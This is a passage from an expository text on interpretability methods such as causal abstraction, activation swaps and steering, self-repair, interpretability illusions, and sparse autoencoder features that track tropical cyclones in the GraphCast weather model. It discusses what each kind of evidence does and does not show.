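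The size of the change also helps rule out other quantities. The two cars have the same momentum, so if the direction represented momentum, the swap would leave the output at 10 metres. If it represented speed, the output would rise to 40 metres, because a 2-tonne car at 20 m/s has 400 kJ of kinetic energy.

Scaling allows a similar check. Doubling the amount should double the distance if the direction carries kinetic energy, and quadruple it if the direction carries speed. Removal is usually a weaker test because almost any damage to a network makes its predictions worse, so Harding requires the output to get worse in an expected way.

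### Causal abstraction

Causal abstraction generalizes the idea behind the swap. It defines a network as implementing a calculation if corresponding changes to the network and the calculation produce corresponding results.

Take the calculation that first finds E = ½mv² and then divides by F. Someone can override its first step for car A, replacing 100 with 200, and it will return 20 metres. If the matching change to the hidden activations also gives 20 metres, and the same holds for every other pair of cars, the network implements the calculation. Geiger, Harding and Icard (2025), in *How Causal Abstraction Underpins Computational Explanation*, write the condition as

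τ(Run(L_i)) = Run(H_ω(i)).

L is the network, H is the calculation, i is a change to the network and ω(i) is the matching change to the calculation. The function τ translates the network's activations into the calculation's values.

Their main example is a puzzle that psychologists have given to infants and chimpanzees. The task is to decide whether two pairs of objects are alike, meaning that both pairs contain matching objects or neither does. An obvious method is to check each pair for a match and compare the answers. Researchers had previously trained a network on this task and looked for those two checks inside it. They found no grouping of individual hidden units that matched the checks, but they found the checks after rotating the axes of the layer, much as one can recover mass by combining the units for mass plus charge and mass minus charge.

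Researchers report the share of swaps after which the network gives the calculation's answer. We call this share swap accuracy. *When Do Learned Blocks Preserve Causal Meaning?* (2026) points out that even high agreement under matched changes does not by itself show where a quantity is in the network. Locating it requires explicitly assigning each quantity to its own part of the network.

The definition also makes it unclear when a network misrepresents something. Suppose a network solves the two-pairs task except on one input, where its activations wrongly mark a pair as matching. We would naturally say that the network misrepresents that pair. But a slightly different calculation, with the mistake written into its first step, would fit the network perfectly, and under that description the network misrepresents nothing. Geiger and colleagues suggest that the simpler calculation, without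 the mistake, may still explain more, partly because it may better predict what the network will do next.

### How a transformer predicts a spring

Kantamneni, Liu and Tegmark (2024), in *How Do Transformers "Do" Physics?*, intervened on networks that perform a physical calculation. They trained 25 small transformers, with one to five layers and hidden sizes from 2 to 32, to predict the motion of a weight on a spring. Each network received a series of positions and velocities and predicted the next pair. The spring's natural frequency ω and the time step Δt varied between series, so the network had to infer their effect from the data.

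The researchers wanted to know which numerical method the networks used. Every method has an intermediate quantity, which is neither an input nor an output, and they proposed four criteria for deciding whether a network uses a method:

1. A probe can predict the intermediate quantity from the hidden activations.
2. Networks that encode the quantity better also make better predictions.
3. The quantity accounts for nearly all the variance in some of the hidden activations.
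4. Changing the quantity in the hidden activations changes the output as the method predicts.

The researchers developed these criteria on an easier task, in which the network is given pairs of numbers related by y = wx and must predict y for a new x. The obvious intermediate quantity is w, but a network can predict y without computing it. If the first pair is (2, 6) and the new x is 4, y can be found by computing w = 6/2 = 3 and multiplying by 4, or by doubling 6 because x has doubled. When the researchers changed the activations to try to make each of 25 networks behave as if w were 0.5, the change worked in 4 networks, partly worked in 5 and failed in 16.

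#### Three candidate methods

For a spring without friction, the next position and velocity are

next x = cos(ωΔt) x + (sin(ωΔt)/ω) v

next v = −ω sin(ωΔt) x + cos(ωΔt) v.

The four multipliers form a 2 × 2 matrix, called a matrix exponential, and multiplying by it gives the exact answer. The other two candidates are approximations. The linear multistep method combines rates of change from several past steps. The Taylor expansion starts from the current step and adds corrections for velocity, acceleration and further rates of change. Each approximation has its own matrix as an intermediate quantity.

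| Test | Linear multistep | Taylor expansion | Matrix exponential |
|---|---|---|---|
| Best probe result (R²) | 0.66 | 0.67 | 0.84 |
| Correlation between encoding and performance | 0.73 | 0.74 | 0.89 |
| Most variance explained in hidden activations | 0.42 | 0.53 | 0.78 |
| Networks that beat guessing after the intervention | 44% | 44% | 72% |

For the last test, Kantamneni and colleagues replaced a network's hidden activations with ones that a linear fit generated from the intermediate quantity alone. With the matrix exponential's quantity, 18 of the 25 networks still predicted better than guessing the average, and errors were about a tenth of those with the other methods. In two networks, they also changed the time step before generating the activations and checked whether the predictions followed the new time step. The matrix exponential again did best, even in the network where the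 other two methods' quantities explained the hidden activations best.

The result makes sense, because the time steps in the data were as long as a full cycle of the spring. A weight on the spring that starts at rest at position 1 is back at 1 after a full cycle, but a Taylor expansion with terms up to the third power of the time step gives a position of about −18.7.

All three matrices depend on the same ω and Δt, so evidence for one tends to look like evidence for the others. The researchers tested this by generating artificial activations from the matrix exponential alone. The other two methods scored about as well on the first and third criteria as they had in the real networks, so their scores there could be by-products of the networks using the matrix exponential.

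#### How far the evidence goes

There is good evidence that these networks use something close to the matrix exponential, but doing better than a guess is a weak test for an intervention. Kantamneni and colleagues call the third criterion weak causal evidence, but it involves no change to the network, so it is another correlation.

As with the matching method, the answer also depends on the list of candidates. For a spring without friction, one can find the next position exactly from the last two:

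next x = 2 cos(ωΔt) × current x − previous x.

This rule was not on the list. A network that followed it would need cos(ωΔt), which makes up two of the four entries in the matrix exponential, so it might do fairly well on the same tests. The researchers acknowledge that the networks could also be using other methods.

The results were much weaker for springs with friction. The best probe result for the matrix exponential fell from 0.84 to 0.54, and the largest share of variance it explained fell from 0.78 to 0.16. Even together, the three methods explained less than a quarter of the variance in the hidden activations, and the researchers reported no intervention score. They suggest that the networks may have used a different method, or that motion that dies away needs less precise calculation. Yet networks trained only on springs that swing back and forth as they slow down could also predict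 springs with so much friction that they never swing. The networks had evidently learned something general about springs, but none of the three methods explains it well.

### Steering a model of many physical systems

In *Physics Steering*, Fear, McCabe and colleagues (2025) tried interventions on Walrus, a much larger network. Walrus is a transformer trained on simulations of many physical systems, including fluids, exploding stars and sound waves. It predicts how a simulation will continue, one step at a time.

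The researchers began with shear flow, in which neighbouring streams of fluid move at different speeds. Depending on the conditions, the fluid either flows smoothly or rolls up into vortices. They took Walrus's activations from the last block before the decoder, averaged them separately over simulations with vortices and smooth simulations, and subtracted one average from the other. Then, at every step of a new simulation, they added a multiple α of this difference to the activations and rescaled them to their original overall size.

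Subtracting the vortex direction gradually turned a flow with two large vortices into a smooth one. Walrus predicts the change from one step to the next, so the same result could occur if the intervention merely suppressed change and left the fluid in its smooth starting state. Adding the direction to a smooth flow was a better test. It produced slight rotation at small values of α and well-formed vortices at about 0.4 to 0.5.

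Fear and colleagues found two more directions in the same way. One was for diffusion. Adding it blurred the boundary between the fluids, and subtracting it sharpened the boundary. The other came from two versions of the same simulation with different frame rates. Adding it made the vortex form earlier, and subtracting it delayed the vortex.

#### Other physical systems

They then used directions from shear flow in three other systems, usually averaging each direction over all positions because the grids differed.

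- In a fluid heated from below, adding the vortex direction made convection start earlier and grow larger, and subtracting it did the opposite.
- In colliding gases, the vortex direction added swirls, especially along shock fronts, where real vortices tend to form. The speed direction made the shock fronts move faster.
- In a simulated chemical reaction, the vortex direction turned small moving spots into spirals.

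The chemical result is the most surprising because the simulation contains no flowing fluid and so no vortices. Fear and colleagues suggest that Walrus has an abstract representation of rotation. The result also makes it less likely that the direction represents vorticity, the local spin of a fluid. It might instead represent something about shape, which the decoder renders as a vortex in one system and a spiral in another.

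The researchers raise a similar question about what steering does. It might introduce a small disturbance that Walrus then simulates correctly, make Walrus follow altered but consistent physics, or just make the picture look more like a vortex. Their evidence is mixed. Steering usually changed pressure and velocity along with the visible pattern, as real vortices would. But when they kept the direction's spatial pattern instead of averaging over positions, both adding and subtracting the direction increased convection in the heated fluid. In shear flow, subtracting it inverted the pressure pattern, although removing a vortex should flatten it.

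Fear and colleagues judged these effects by looking at the simulated fields, so they have no measured figure like the 20 metres in the braking example. It would help to measure how much vorticity a given α adds, and to check whether random directions of the same size ever produce swirls. The study is good evidence that these directions can control the output, but weaker evidence that Walrus normally uses them to calculate what a fluid will do.

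Later work has extended the approach to other models. *Causal Physics Steering in Video World Models via Concept Activation Vectors* (2026) used linear probes to find directions for physical plausibility in VideoMAE, a model trained on video. Steering worked in a particular group of layers, and the physics direction was at right angles to the motion direction. The researchers had not yet turned the altered activations into video, so they had shown an effect only on the model's internal representations. Other researchers have steered hurricane forecasts in GraphCast.

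### Activations outside the normal range

An intervention can put a network in a state that no real input would produce. In the braking example, setting kinetic energy to zero corresponds to a parked car. If the training data contained only moving cars, the network's response is weak evidence of how it normally works.

*Every Ablation Is a Dose* (2026) treats each removal as a dose and measures how a direction's effect changes with the dose. Setting a direction to zero and setting it to its average can differ greatly in dose, and either may fall outside the normal range. Swapping is safer because the value comes from a real input, but it can still create an unnatural combination, such as a bicycle with the kinetic energy of a loaded lorry.

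A change of this kind can also activate parts of the network that are normally idle. For example, the weather unit described earlier affects the output only above 60 °C. Raising its activation to the value for 80 °C would change the forecast, and someone might wrongly conclude that the network uses the unit to forecast ordinary weather. *Addressing divergent representations from causal interventions on neural networks* (2025) calls these normally idle parts hidden pathways. It distinguishes harmless departures from the normal range, such as changes that later layers ignore, from those that mislead researchers about how the network works.

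Fear and colleagues found that a small change to Walrus's activations was enough to produce vortices in a smooth flow that was already close to forming them, and the result looked natural. When the flow was far from forming vortices, they had to make such a large change that the pressure and velocity became completely distorted. The small change is better evidence about Walrus, even though the large one has a more dramatic effect.

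### Later layers that compensate

Removing something a network uses may have little effect on its output, because later layers can compensate. *The Hydra Effect* (2023) reported that disabling one attention layer in a language model caused another to compensate. This happened even in models trained without dropout, which might otherwise have explained the compensation, since it trains a network with parts missing.

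In *Explorations of Self-Repair in Language Models*, Rushing and Nanda (2024) removed single attention heads, the components that move information between words, from models of several families and sizes. They also found that later layers compensated for the loss, but imperfectly and to a degree that varied greatly from one text to another. Sometimes the later layers overcorrected.

One cause of self-repair is that many networks rescale their activations to a standard size before each layer. Suppose two components contribute 3 and 4 in directions at right angles, for a total length of 5. Rescaled to a length of 1, they become 0.6 and 0.8. If someone removes the first component, the second grows by a quarter, from 0.8 to 1, because of the rescaling alone. Rushing and Nanda found that both this rescaling and small sets of neurons contribute to self-repair.

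*Every Ablation Is a Dose* raises the concern that some apparent repair may also come from the intervention itself. In any case, if removing a quantity changes nothing, that is weak evidence that the network doesn't use it. Swapping in a different value has the same problem if the network also carries the quantity somewhere else, since the second copy still has the old value.

### Swaps that work through inactive directions

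A swap can also succeed for the wrong reason. Makelov, Lange and Nanda (2023), in *Is This the Subspace You Are Looking for?*, show this with a network that copies a number x to its output. Its three hidden units, h₁, h₂ and h₃, have activations x, 0 and x, and its output is 2h₂ + h₃. The first unit varies with x but has no effect on the output, and the second would affect the output but is always zero, so only the third carries x to the output.

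Suppose we now swap along the direction halfway between the first two units, replacing the component for an input of 1 with the component for an input of 5. The activations change from (1, 0, 1) to (3, 2, 1). The output becomes 2 × 2 + 1 = 5, as it should after a successful swap, even though the third unit still holds 1. The swap passed information about the difference between the inputs from the first unit to the second, which is normally inactive.

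Makelov and colleagues found a similar case in the language model GPT-2. In their task, the model reads a sentence that mentions Mary and John and then describes John giving something away, and it must name Mary as the recipient. GPT-2 relies partly on which name came first. The researchers searched for a direction that represents this order, so that swapping the value along it would make the model answer "John". They looked in the hidden units of one layer and in the residual stream, the running total to which every layer adds its output. In the table, a fall of more than 100% means that the model, on average, came to prefer the wrong name.

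| What they swapped | Fall in preference for the right name | Answers changed |
|---|---|---|
| All hidden units in the layer | −8% | 0% |
| Best direction in the layer | 47% | 4.2% |
| Same direction, without the part that later weights ignore | 14% | 0.2% |
| Best direction in the residual stream | 141% | 74.8% |
| Same direction, without the part that later weights ignore | 128% | 63.1% |

Swapping one direction in the layer has a large effect, which is suspicious because swapping the whole layer has none of the intended effect. Removing the part of the direction that later weights map to zero also eliminates most of the effect. The direction in the residual stream easily passes the same test.

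#### The reply

Wu, Geiger and colleagues (2024) reject the word "illusion" in *A Reply to Makelov et al. (2023)'s "Interpretability Illusion" Arguments*. They argue that a direction can be a faithful representation even if later weights ignore part of it, because activations can vary in ways that have no effect later in the network. As an example, they apply the test to the third unit of the copying network, which everyone agrees is the right one. After they remove the part that later weights ignore, a swap from 1 to 5 produces an output of only 1.8 instead of 5.

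That number depends on the direction's length, which shrinks when part of the direction is dropped. Wu and colleagues don't rescale it afterward. The same calculation gives 2.6 for the misleading direction, which makes it look better than the right one. If both directions are rescaled to length 1, both give the full 5. Either way, the test can't tell the right direction from the misleading one in this network. Makelov and colleagues also accept that the distinction is artificial here, since rotating the hidden layer's axes can swap the two directions.

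Wu and colleagues also say that changing 4.2% of answers amounts to finding nothing, and that their own swaps often change about 85%. Makelov and colleagues had argued that a partial effect still matters, because several components in GPT-2 contribute to the answer and three like this one would together change it. Both points are reasonable. Anyone who saw the low score should have distrusted this direction, but a researcher who looked only at the 47% could easily have been misled.

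### When any network fits any calculation

Causal abstraction needs a mapping between the network's activations and the values in the calculation. If the mapping can be any reversible function, the mapping itself can do the calculation.

Swapping a quantity's value between two examples can change the output as expected even if the layer doesn't contain that quantity and the network never calculates it. Suppose a network predicts a car's stopping distance, and one of its layers merely copies the inputs: mass, speed and braking force. For car A these are 2, 10 and 10. A reversible mapping can replace speed with kinetic energy, ½mv², which gives 2, 100 and 10. If we then replace the 100 with car B's kinetic energy of 200 and map back, the speed becomes √(2 × 200/2), or about 14.1 m/s. Any accurate network will predict 20 metres from these inputs, which is the correct distance for a kinetic energy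 of 200 and a braking force of 10.

Sutter, Minder and colleagues (2025), in *The Non-Linear Representation Dilemma*, proved a general version of this. With unrestricted mappings, any network implements any calculation under five conditions:

1. The possible inputs form a countable set, as texts do.
2. No two inputs give the same activations in any layer.
3. Every layer has activations that can produce each possible output.
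4. The steps of the calculation can be matched, in order, to parts of the network.
5. The network solves the task.

Their experiments suggest the last condition is not always needed. On the task with Mary and John, a flexible mapping reached 100% swap accuracy in language models with random weights. It could also fit the calculation to trained models too small to learn the task.

Sutter and colleagues discuss two replies. One is to require the mapping to work on new inputs. When they tested a mapping on names that were not in its training data, swap accuracy was low, so the mapping had probably memorised details of the names. The other is to allow only rotations, like the one that revealed the two checks in the puzzle about pairs. In their language-model experiments, rotations worked well only once the model had learned the task. But a rotation would miss a quantity that the network encodes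 in a more complicated way, so interventions don't settle the old disagreement about how powerful a probe should be.

#### Linear mappings can fail too

*Parasite Features* (Sutter, Yao and colleagues, 2026) showed that even linear mappings can mislead, because they can join two unrelated directions, one that separates the inputs and another that changes the output. The network may normally use both directions, whereas the unit in the copying network was inactive.

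Their most worrying example is addition. To add 27 and 64, people carry a one from the units column to the tens. Llama 3.1, a language model that gets over 99% of two-digit sums right, might do the same. If it does, replacing the carry value in its activations with the "no carry" value from 18 + 11 should change the answer from 91 to 81. A direction in the activations where this swap worked could not be found using rotations alone, but it could be found using a mapping that also stretched two dimensions.

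Sutter and colleagues then removed those two dimensions. Llama still got 98.8% of sums right, compared with 99.1% normally, so it hardly seemed to need them. They acknowledge that later layers might have compensated, so they also moved the activations to many points in the two dimensions and recorded the answers. One diagonal separated sums with a carry from sums without, and moving along the other diagonal raised or lowered the answer by ten. They did the same for singular and plural verbs in another model, which handles these verbs correctly. There, singular and plural sentences already lay in the regions that produced the matching verbs.

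## Cyclone features inside the GraphCast weather model

Researchers have tried most of these methods on GraphCast, so it is a good model for comparing what each kind of evidence adds. They have paid most attention to tropical cyclones (hurricanes and typhoons), which are easy to locate and which weather agencies record in detail.

### How GraphCast makes a forecast

GraphCast receives the state of the atmosphere now and six hours ago, and predicts the state six hours from now. To forecast further ahead, users feed its predictions back in as inputs, so a ten-day forecast takes 40 steps. It learned from about 40 years of ERA5, a record of past weather that combines observations with a physical model. The data include pressure, wind, temperature and humidity, but they contain no cyclone labels. GraphCast can still forecast cyclone tracks, and *GraphCast* (2022), the paper that introduced the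 model, evaluates these forecasts.

The hidden layers work on a mesh of 40,962 nodes covering the globe. The mesh starts as a solid with 20 triangular faces and 12 corners, and splitting every face into four, six times in a row, adds the remaining nodes. Each node has 512 hidden activations, which each of the 16 layers updates using information from connected nodes. The mesh keeps the long connections from its coarser versions, so some nodes exchange information with distant parts of the globe and others only with nearby ones.

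### Sparse autoencoders

A single hidden unit often responds to several unrelated things. One proposed reason is that a network can store more patterns than it has units if each pattern has its own direction in the layer and only a few patterns are present at once. To look for these directions, researchers train a second, smaller network, called a sparse autoencoder, on the first network's activations, leaving the first network unchanged.

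Let v be the 512 activations at one node. The autoencoder first computes

α = TopK(W(v − b)).

The matrix W turns the 512 numbers into 4,096 scores. TopK keeps the 32 largest and sets the rest to zero. The autoencoder then rebuilds the activations from what is left:

v̂ = α₁d₁ + α₂d₂ + … + α₄₀₉₆d₄₀₉₆ + b.

Each d is a vector of 512 numbers, scaled to length 1, that gives a direction. These directions are the features, and α₁, α₂ and so on are their activations. Training adjusts W, b and the directions to make v̂ as close to v as possible.

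For example, suppose a layer has two units and the autoencoder has three features, (1, 0), (0, 1) and (0.6, 0.8). The autoencoder can use only one feature at a time. If W contains the same three directions and b is zero, activations of (3, 4) give scores of 3, 4 and 5. The autoencoder keeps the 5 and rebuilds the activations exactly, as 5 × (0.6, 0.8) = (3, 4). Without the third feature, it would need both of the others. Training therefore favours directions that match common combinations of activations.

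In *Towards mechanistic understanding in a data-driven weather model*, MacMillan and Ouellette trained autoencoders like this on 2.39 billion sets of activations from GraphCast's eighth layer. They added a term to the training objective to revive dead features, meaning those that never reach the top 32.

Researchers have to choose a quantity before they train a probe. They can train a sparse autoencoder without choosing one, but it produces 4,096 unlabeled directions, and they then have to work out what each one tracks.

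### The feature that tracks cyclones

MacMillan and Ouellette compared the features with a crowdsourced record of cyclone positions from 2019 to 2021. Only about one node in 10,000 lies inside a cyclone, so a detector that never reported one would be right 99.99% of the time. They therefore used the F1 score, which combines precision (the share of flagged nodes that are in a cyclone) and recall (the share of cyclone nodes that the detector flags).

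F1 = 2 × precision × recall / (precision + recall)

If a cyclone covers 10 nodes and a detector flags 20 nodes, six of them correctly, the detector's precision is 0.3, its recall is 0.6 and its F1 score is 0.4, where 1 is a perfect score.

For each feature, the researchers fitted a logistic regression with that feature's activation as its only input. The best feature, number 3243, had an F1 of 0.48, compared with 0.01 for the best single hidden unit. On maps, feature 3243 is active in all the major cyclone regions, and its activation follows Hurricane Ida and Typhoon Hagibis as they move.

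The gap between 0.48 and 0.01 shows that the information about cyclones is spread over many units, as mass is in the network that stores mass plus charge and mass minus charge. It doesn't show that a sparse autoencoder was necessary. A feature's score before TopK is a weighted sum of the 512 activations, so a linear probe trained on the whole layer would have been a fairer comparison than a single unit. However, the autoencoder found this direction without any cyclone labels, which a linear probe would need.

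The researchers brought in the labels afterwards to name the feature. To do this, they applied the matching method to a hidden layer instead of the outputs. A match there has the same weaknesses as a match with the outputs.

A feature that tracks a proxy for cyclones can match the cyclone record just as well as one that represents cyclones. Cyclones have low pressure, fast winds, heavy rain and strong vorticity near the surface, so a feature that tracked any of these would overlap with the record. MacMillan and Ouellette acknowledge that the feature might simply respond when vorticity passes some threshold. Anyone can calculate vorticity from the winds that GraphCast receives, so the F1 of vorticity would be a useful baseline.

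The autoencoder can't solve this problem, because its training doesn't reward separating things that occur together. If low pressure and strong spin always occurred together, one feature could represent both, leaving room in the top 32 for something else. *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026), a text on the theory of deep learning, states more generally that, without further assumptions, no method that learns only by reconstructing the activations can reliably tell apart two features that always occur together.

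### Sea ice and an untrained GraphCast

Two other features rise and fall over the year with the extent of sea ice, one in the Arctic and one in the Antarctic. GraphCast neither receives nor predicts sea ice, so MacMillan and Ouellette suggest that it infers the ice from other data. They add that they have shown only a correlation.

Sea ice follows the seasons, as snow does in the river model, so a feature that tracked cold air over the polar oceans would show much the same yearly cycle. A better test would compare the feature's activity on the same date in years with much more and much less ice than usual.

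They also trained an autoencoder on a GraphCast with random weights. Its features had daily and yearly cycles too, so the cycles come partly from the weather data and are not evidence of learning. The researchers then mapped each network's 20 most active features. The trained network's features looked much more like weather patterns, while the random network's were mostly active in fixed regions of the globe.

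This comparison is encouraging, but it relies on looking at maps and does not include the best cyclone F1 score in the untrained network. That score would be useful because Heap, Lawson and colleagues (2025), in *Automated Interpretability Metrics Do Not Distinguish Trained and Random Transformers*, found that autoencoders fitted to random language models often score about as well as those fitted to trained ones, both at reconstructing activations and in automated tests of how well a short description matches a feature.

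### Five autoencoders and 205 cyclones

MacMillan and Ouellette's cyclone feature comes from one autoencoder, trained once. In *Tropical Cyclone Attributes in Sparse Autoencoder Features of an AI Weather Model*, Liu, Li and colleagues (2026) checked how much the result depends on the training run. They trained five autoencoders for each of GraphCast's 16 layers, with the same settings but different random starting weights, and compared the features with 205 cyclones from 2018 and 2019.

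They looked at three attributes of a cyclone:

- **Position:** how well the nodes where a feature is active overlap with the area of strong winds. They measured this with F1 too, but without fitting a regression, so their scores are not directly comparable with the 0.48.
- **Intensity:** whether the feature's peak activation in the storm is high when the pressure is unusually low, with both scaled to run from 0 to 1.
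- **Pressure structure:** the rank correlation, around the storm, between the feature's activation and how far the pressure is below normal.

In the main autoencoder for the eighth layer, the feature that best matched cyclone position had a median F1 of 0.512, and the next three had 0.203, 0.186 and 0.154. The best feature also had the highest correlation with pressure structure of the four, at 0.644. Two of the others had negative correlations, so they were active in roughly the right place but tended to be weaker where the pressure was lowest.

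Liu and colleagues measured how widely each attribute is spread across the features by converting the scores into shares p that add up to 1 and calculating 1/Σp². This effective number of features is 1 if one feature has the whole score, and 4 if four features have a quarter each. It was 18.5 for position, 59.5 for pressure structure and 703 for intensity. About four features accounted for the overlap between position and pressure structure.

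The figure for intensity is probably inflated. A feature scores above zero if its scaled activation is typically closer to the storm's scaled intensity than a constant guess of zero would be. The typical scaled intensity was about 0.25, so a feature that stayed near 0.25 in every storm would score well without tracking intensity. The other two measures don't have this problem, since they depend on where a feature is active.

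#### When the feature and the storm record disagree

Hurricane Dorian shows how the match changes over a storm's life. While Dorian was forming, the best feature was weak and covered only part of the storm. The feature's F1 reached 0.846 on 1 September 2019, when the hurricane was well organised, then fell as the storm weakened, even though Dorian was still in the official record.

One could interpret the feature as representing cyclones but misrepresenting weak ones, or as correctly representing something narrower, such as a compact, well-organised vortex. The same ambiguity arose in the snow network, where a unit might have misrepresented temperature or correctly represented altitude.

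#### Five runs, five different leaders

Across the five autoencoders for the eighth layer, the F1 of the best feature ranged from 0.345 to 0.512, and its lead over the next best ranged from 0.027 to 0.308. In one autoencoder, the best feature for position was not the best of the top four for pressure structure. A researcher who trained only one autoencoder might therefore have found one clear cyclone feature, as in the main autoencoder, or two nearly tied ones, depending on the random start.

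Every autoencoder had features that matched the storms, and in every layer the feature that best matched storm position also correlated positively with pressure structure. Liu and colleagues conclude that this overall arrangement is reproducible, although the individual features are not. That seems right, but we would expect the same arrangement from the storms themselves, because low pressure occurs where the storm is. They acknowledge that they can't separate the effects of the storms, GraphCast and the autoencoders.

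#### Six hours ahead

For each layer, Liu and colleagues took the best feature for position and compared its activations with the storm's present position and its position six hours later, the time GraphCast was predicting. Up to the seventh layer, the features matched the present position at least as well as the later one. From the eighth layer onwards, they matched the later position better, and the same was true of the pressure structure from the ninth layer. Intensity showed no clear shift.

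This makes it less likely that the deeper features merely copy the input, which doesn't contain the later position. It also agrees with what Beylich and colleagues found when they decoded whole weather maps from the same layers. The general direction of the shift is expected, since the last layer determines the forecast, but the result also shows where the change occurs and is a more specific match than a single F1 score.

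Liu and colleagues write that their comparisons establish "correspondence rather than use", and that finding out whether GraphCast relies on these features would require an intervention.

### Why features change from one run to the next

Research on language models suggests that autoencoders normally learn somewhat different features each time they are trained. Paulo and Belrose (2025), in *Sparse Autoencoders Trained on the Same Data Learn Different Features*, trained autoencoders that differed only in their random starting weights and matched the most similar features. For the largest model they tested, Llama 3 8B, only 30% of an autoencoder's 131,000 features had a close counterpart in the other run. Autoencoders that use TopK, as those for GraphCast do, varied more than an older type that penalises large activations. Some features without a counterpart were easy to describe, so a clear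 interpretation doesn't show that a feature would appear in another run.

The features an autoencoder learns also depend on how many it can have. Leask, Bussmann and colleagues (2025), in *Sparse Autoencoders Do Not Find Canonical Units of Analysis*, give the example of a network that represents three colours and three shapes. A small autoencoder might learn six features, one for each colour and one for each shape, and use two of them for a blue square. A larger one could learn nine, one for each combination, and use only one for a blue square. Both rebuild the activations correctly, but the larger one has no feature for "blue".

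They found real cases of this by training a second autoencoder on the directions of the first. For instance, a feature for Einstein broke down into features for scientists, Germany and famous people. Larger autoencoders also contained some information that smaller ones missed completely, so neither size is simply correct.

MacMillan and Ouellette got their best cyclone scores from autoencoders with 2,048 or 4,096 features, and lower scores from larger ones. They suggest that the larger autoencoders might have separate features for hurricanes and typhoons. If so, whether researchers find one concept of a cyclone in GraphCast or several could depend on how many features they give the autoencoder.

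In *Unstable Features, Reproducible Subspaces*, Gerasimov, Rusalev and colleagues (2026) trained 96 autoencoders on one layer of GPT-2 and checked how often each feature reappeared. On average, a feature did so in about 75% of the other runs, but most features came back either nearly every time or almost never. Removing stable features harmed the model's predictions far more than removing unstable ones. Together, the unstable features covered much the same part of the activation space in every run, but each run divided it up differently.

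We don't know whether the cyclone feature is stable between training runs. Nobody has published reappearance rates for GraphCast's features, and Liu and colleagues deliberately did not pair up features between runs. There is reason for some caution, because the unstable features in GPT-2 tended to be active less often, and cyclones cover very few nodes. However, all five of Liu and colleagues' autoencoders for the eighth layer contained at least one feature that matched cyclones reasonably well.

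### Atmospheric rivers, waves and heatwaves

Researchers have looked in the same way for atmospheric rivers, which are long, narrow bands of moist air that carry much of the water vapour outside the tropics. According to Liu and colleagues, Mathai and colleagues reported in *Mechanistic interpretability of atmospheric rivers in GraphCast* (2026) that some GraphCast features track how intense these rivers are, and that these features persist through the layers.

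Atmospheric rivers also show that a sparse autoencoder isn't always needed. In MacMillan and Ouellette's tests, a probe that used hidden units directly had an F1 of 0.30 for rivers. Most of their autoencoders did better, but by much less than for cyclones. MacMillan and Ouellette suggest that this is because rivers correlate strongly with water vapour in the air. A unit that tracked only moisture would then look like a river detector. For blocking, in which a high-pressure system stays in place and diverts the usual weather, they found no good feature, and the best F1 was 0.1.

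*Mechanistic Interpretability Tool for AI Weather Models* uses principal component analysis instead of an autoencoder. It reports directions in GraphCast that appear to follow humidity and large waves in the mid-latitude air flow. It describes these findings as preliminary and based on correlation.

Cheon (2026), in *Beyond Linear Superposition*, replaced the simple cut-off that a standard autoencoder applies to every feature's score with a separate learned curve for each feature. A feature can then stay near zero in ordinary weather and rise steeply in extreme conditions. Cheon compared this autoencoder with a standard one on SONNY, a smaller weather model.

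The new autoencoder made little difference for cyclones. Both it and the standard version had a feature that peaked within 3 degrees of the centre of Typhoon Mangkhut in 2018. For the European heatwave of June 2019, the new version's best feature was within 2 degrees, while the standard version's was 51 degrees away, over the Middle East.

Cheon's conclusion that curves like these are essential for understanding weather models is stronger than the evidence supports. The standard autoencoder was a weak baseline, because nearly half of its features were dead and a typical one was active on only one of the 53 test days. The two versions also used different definitions of a live feature. A better-trained standard autoencoder might have found the heatwave.

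Cheon also steered SONNY by adding the heatwave direction to its activations. This warmed the forecast for Europe by up to 1.42 °C on average, with larger increases over France and Spain. The warming was almost exactly proportional to the amount added. Cheon takes this as a sign that the feature encodes heatwave intensity, but small changes to the input of a smooth function nearly always have proportional effects, whatever their direction. The location of the warming is better evidence. The paper's abstract says that steering also confirmed the typhoon feature, but the paper presents steering results only for heatwaves.

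### Making Hurricane Ida stronger and weaker

Correlations alone can't show whether GraphCast uses feature 3243, so MacMillan and Ouellette changed it. They started a forecast of Hurricane Ida on 28 August 2021, as the storm was rapidly intensifying, and ran it for ten days. At every step, they multiplied the feature's activation by 1 + γ at every node and left the other features alone. Because they also kept the part of the activations that the autoencoder fails to rebuild, the change to a node comes down to

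new v = v + γ × α₃₂₄₃ × d₃₂₄₃.

Where the feature is inactive, α₃₂₄₃ is zero and nothing changes, so the intervention acts mostly on the storm. The experiment used γ values of −0.5, −0.1, −0.05, 0, 0.05, 0.1 and 0.5.

Larger values of γ gave Ida faster winds and a lower central pressure. At every value except 0.5, the storm took roughly its usual path and died out over land. At 0.5, it grew without limit and became physically impossible. A likely reason is that a stronger storm in one forecast step activates the feature more strongly in the next, where the intervention multiplies it again. A factor of 1.05 applied 40 times comes to about 7, while a factor of 1.5 comes to about 11 million. Other cyclones the researchers tried responded similarly.

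#### The physical checks

They then checked whether the altered storms obeyed the laws of physics. Two of the laws they tested hold almost everywhere in the atmosphere. Pressure must fall with height at a rate set by the weight of the air, and air can't appear or disappear. The altered forecasts largely satisfied both.

The third check is specific to rotating storms. Air circling the eye needs an inward push to keep it from flying outwards, and the pressure difference between the eye and its surroundings provides it. The balance is

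g × (slope of the pressure surface) = v²/r + fv,

where g is the acceleration due to gravity, v is now the wind speed, r is the distance from the eye and f reflects the Earth's rotation. Close to the eye, v²/r is much the larger term, so doubling the wind takes almost four times the slope. If the intervention had only sped up the winds, the two sides would no longer have agreed. For moderate values of γ, they did.

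This is stronger evidence than Fear and colleagues had for Walrus, because it includes measurements as well as pictures. But the balance may be better evidence about the rest of GraphCast than about the feature. Eight layers follow the intervention, and the altered forecast then becomes the input to the next step. A model trained on realistic weather may turn almost any slightly stronger storm into a realistic one. MacMillan and Ouellette leave open whether they tested how GraphCast represents cyclones or how well it corrects altered forecasts.

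The experiment shows that changing this direction changes the strength of the storm, which a correlation could not have shown. But it doesn't settle what the feature represents, because increasing a vorticity feature should also produce faster winds and lower pressure.

### Other features that strengthen cyclones

Gu and Last (2026), in *Auditing Learned Dynamics in Weather Models*, show that this worry is realistic. They used MacMillan and Ouellette's autoencoder but changed two features other than 3243, one associated with convection (rising moist air) and the other with near-surface vorticity. They labeled each feature by checking which weather variables were most unusual where it was active. To see how often a label would arise by chance, they rotated the features' locations around the globe so the features no longer lined up with the weather.

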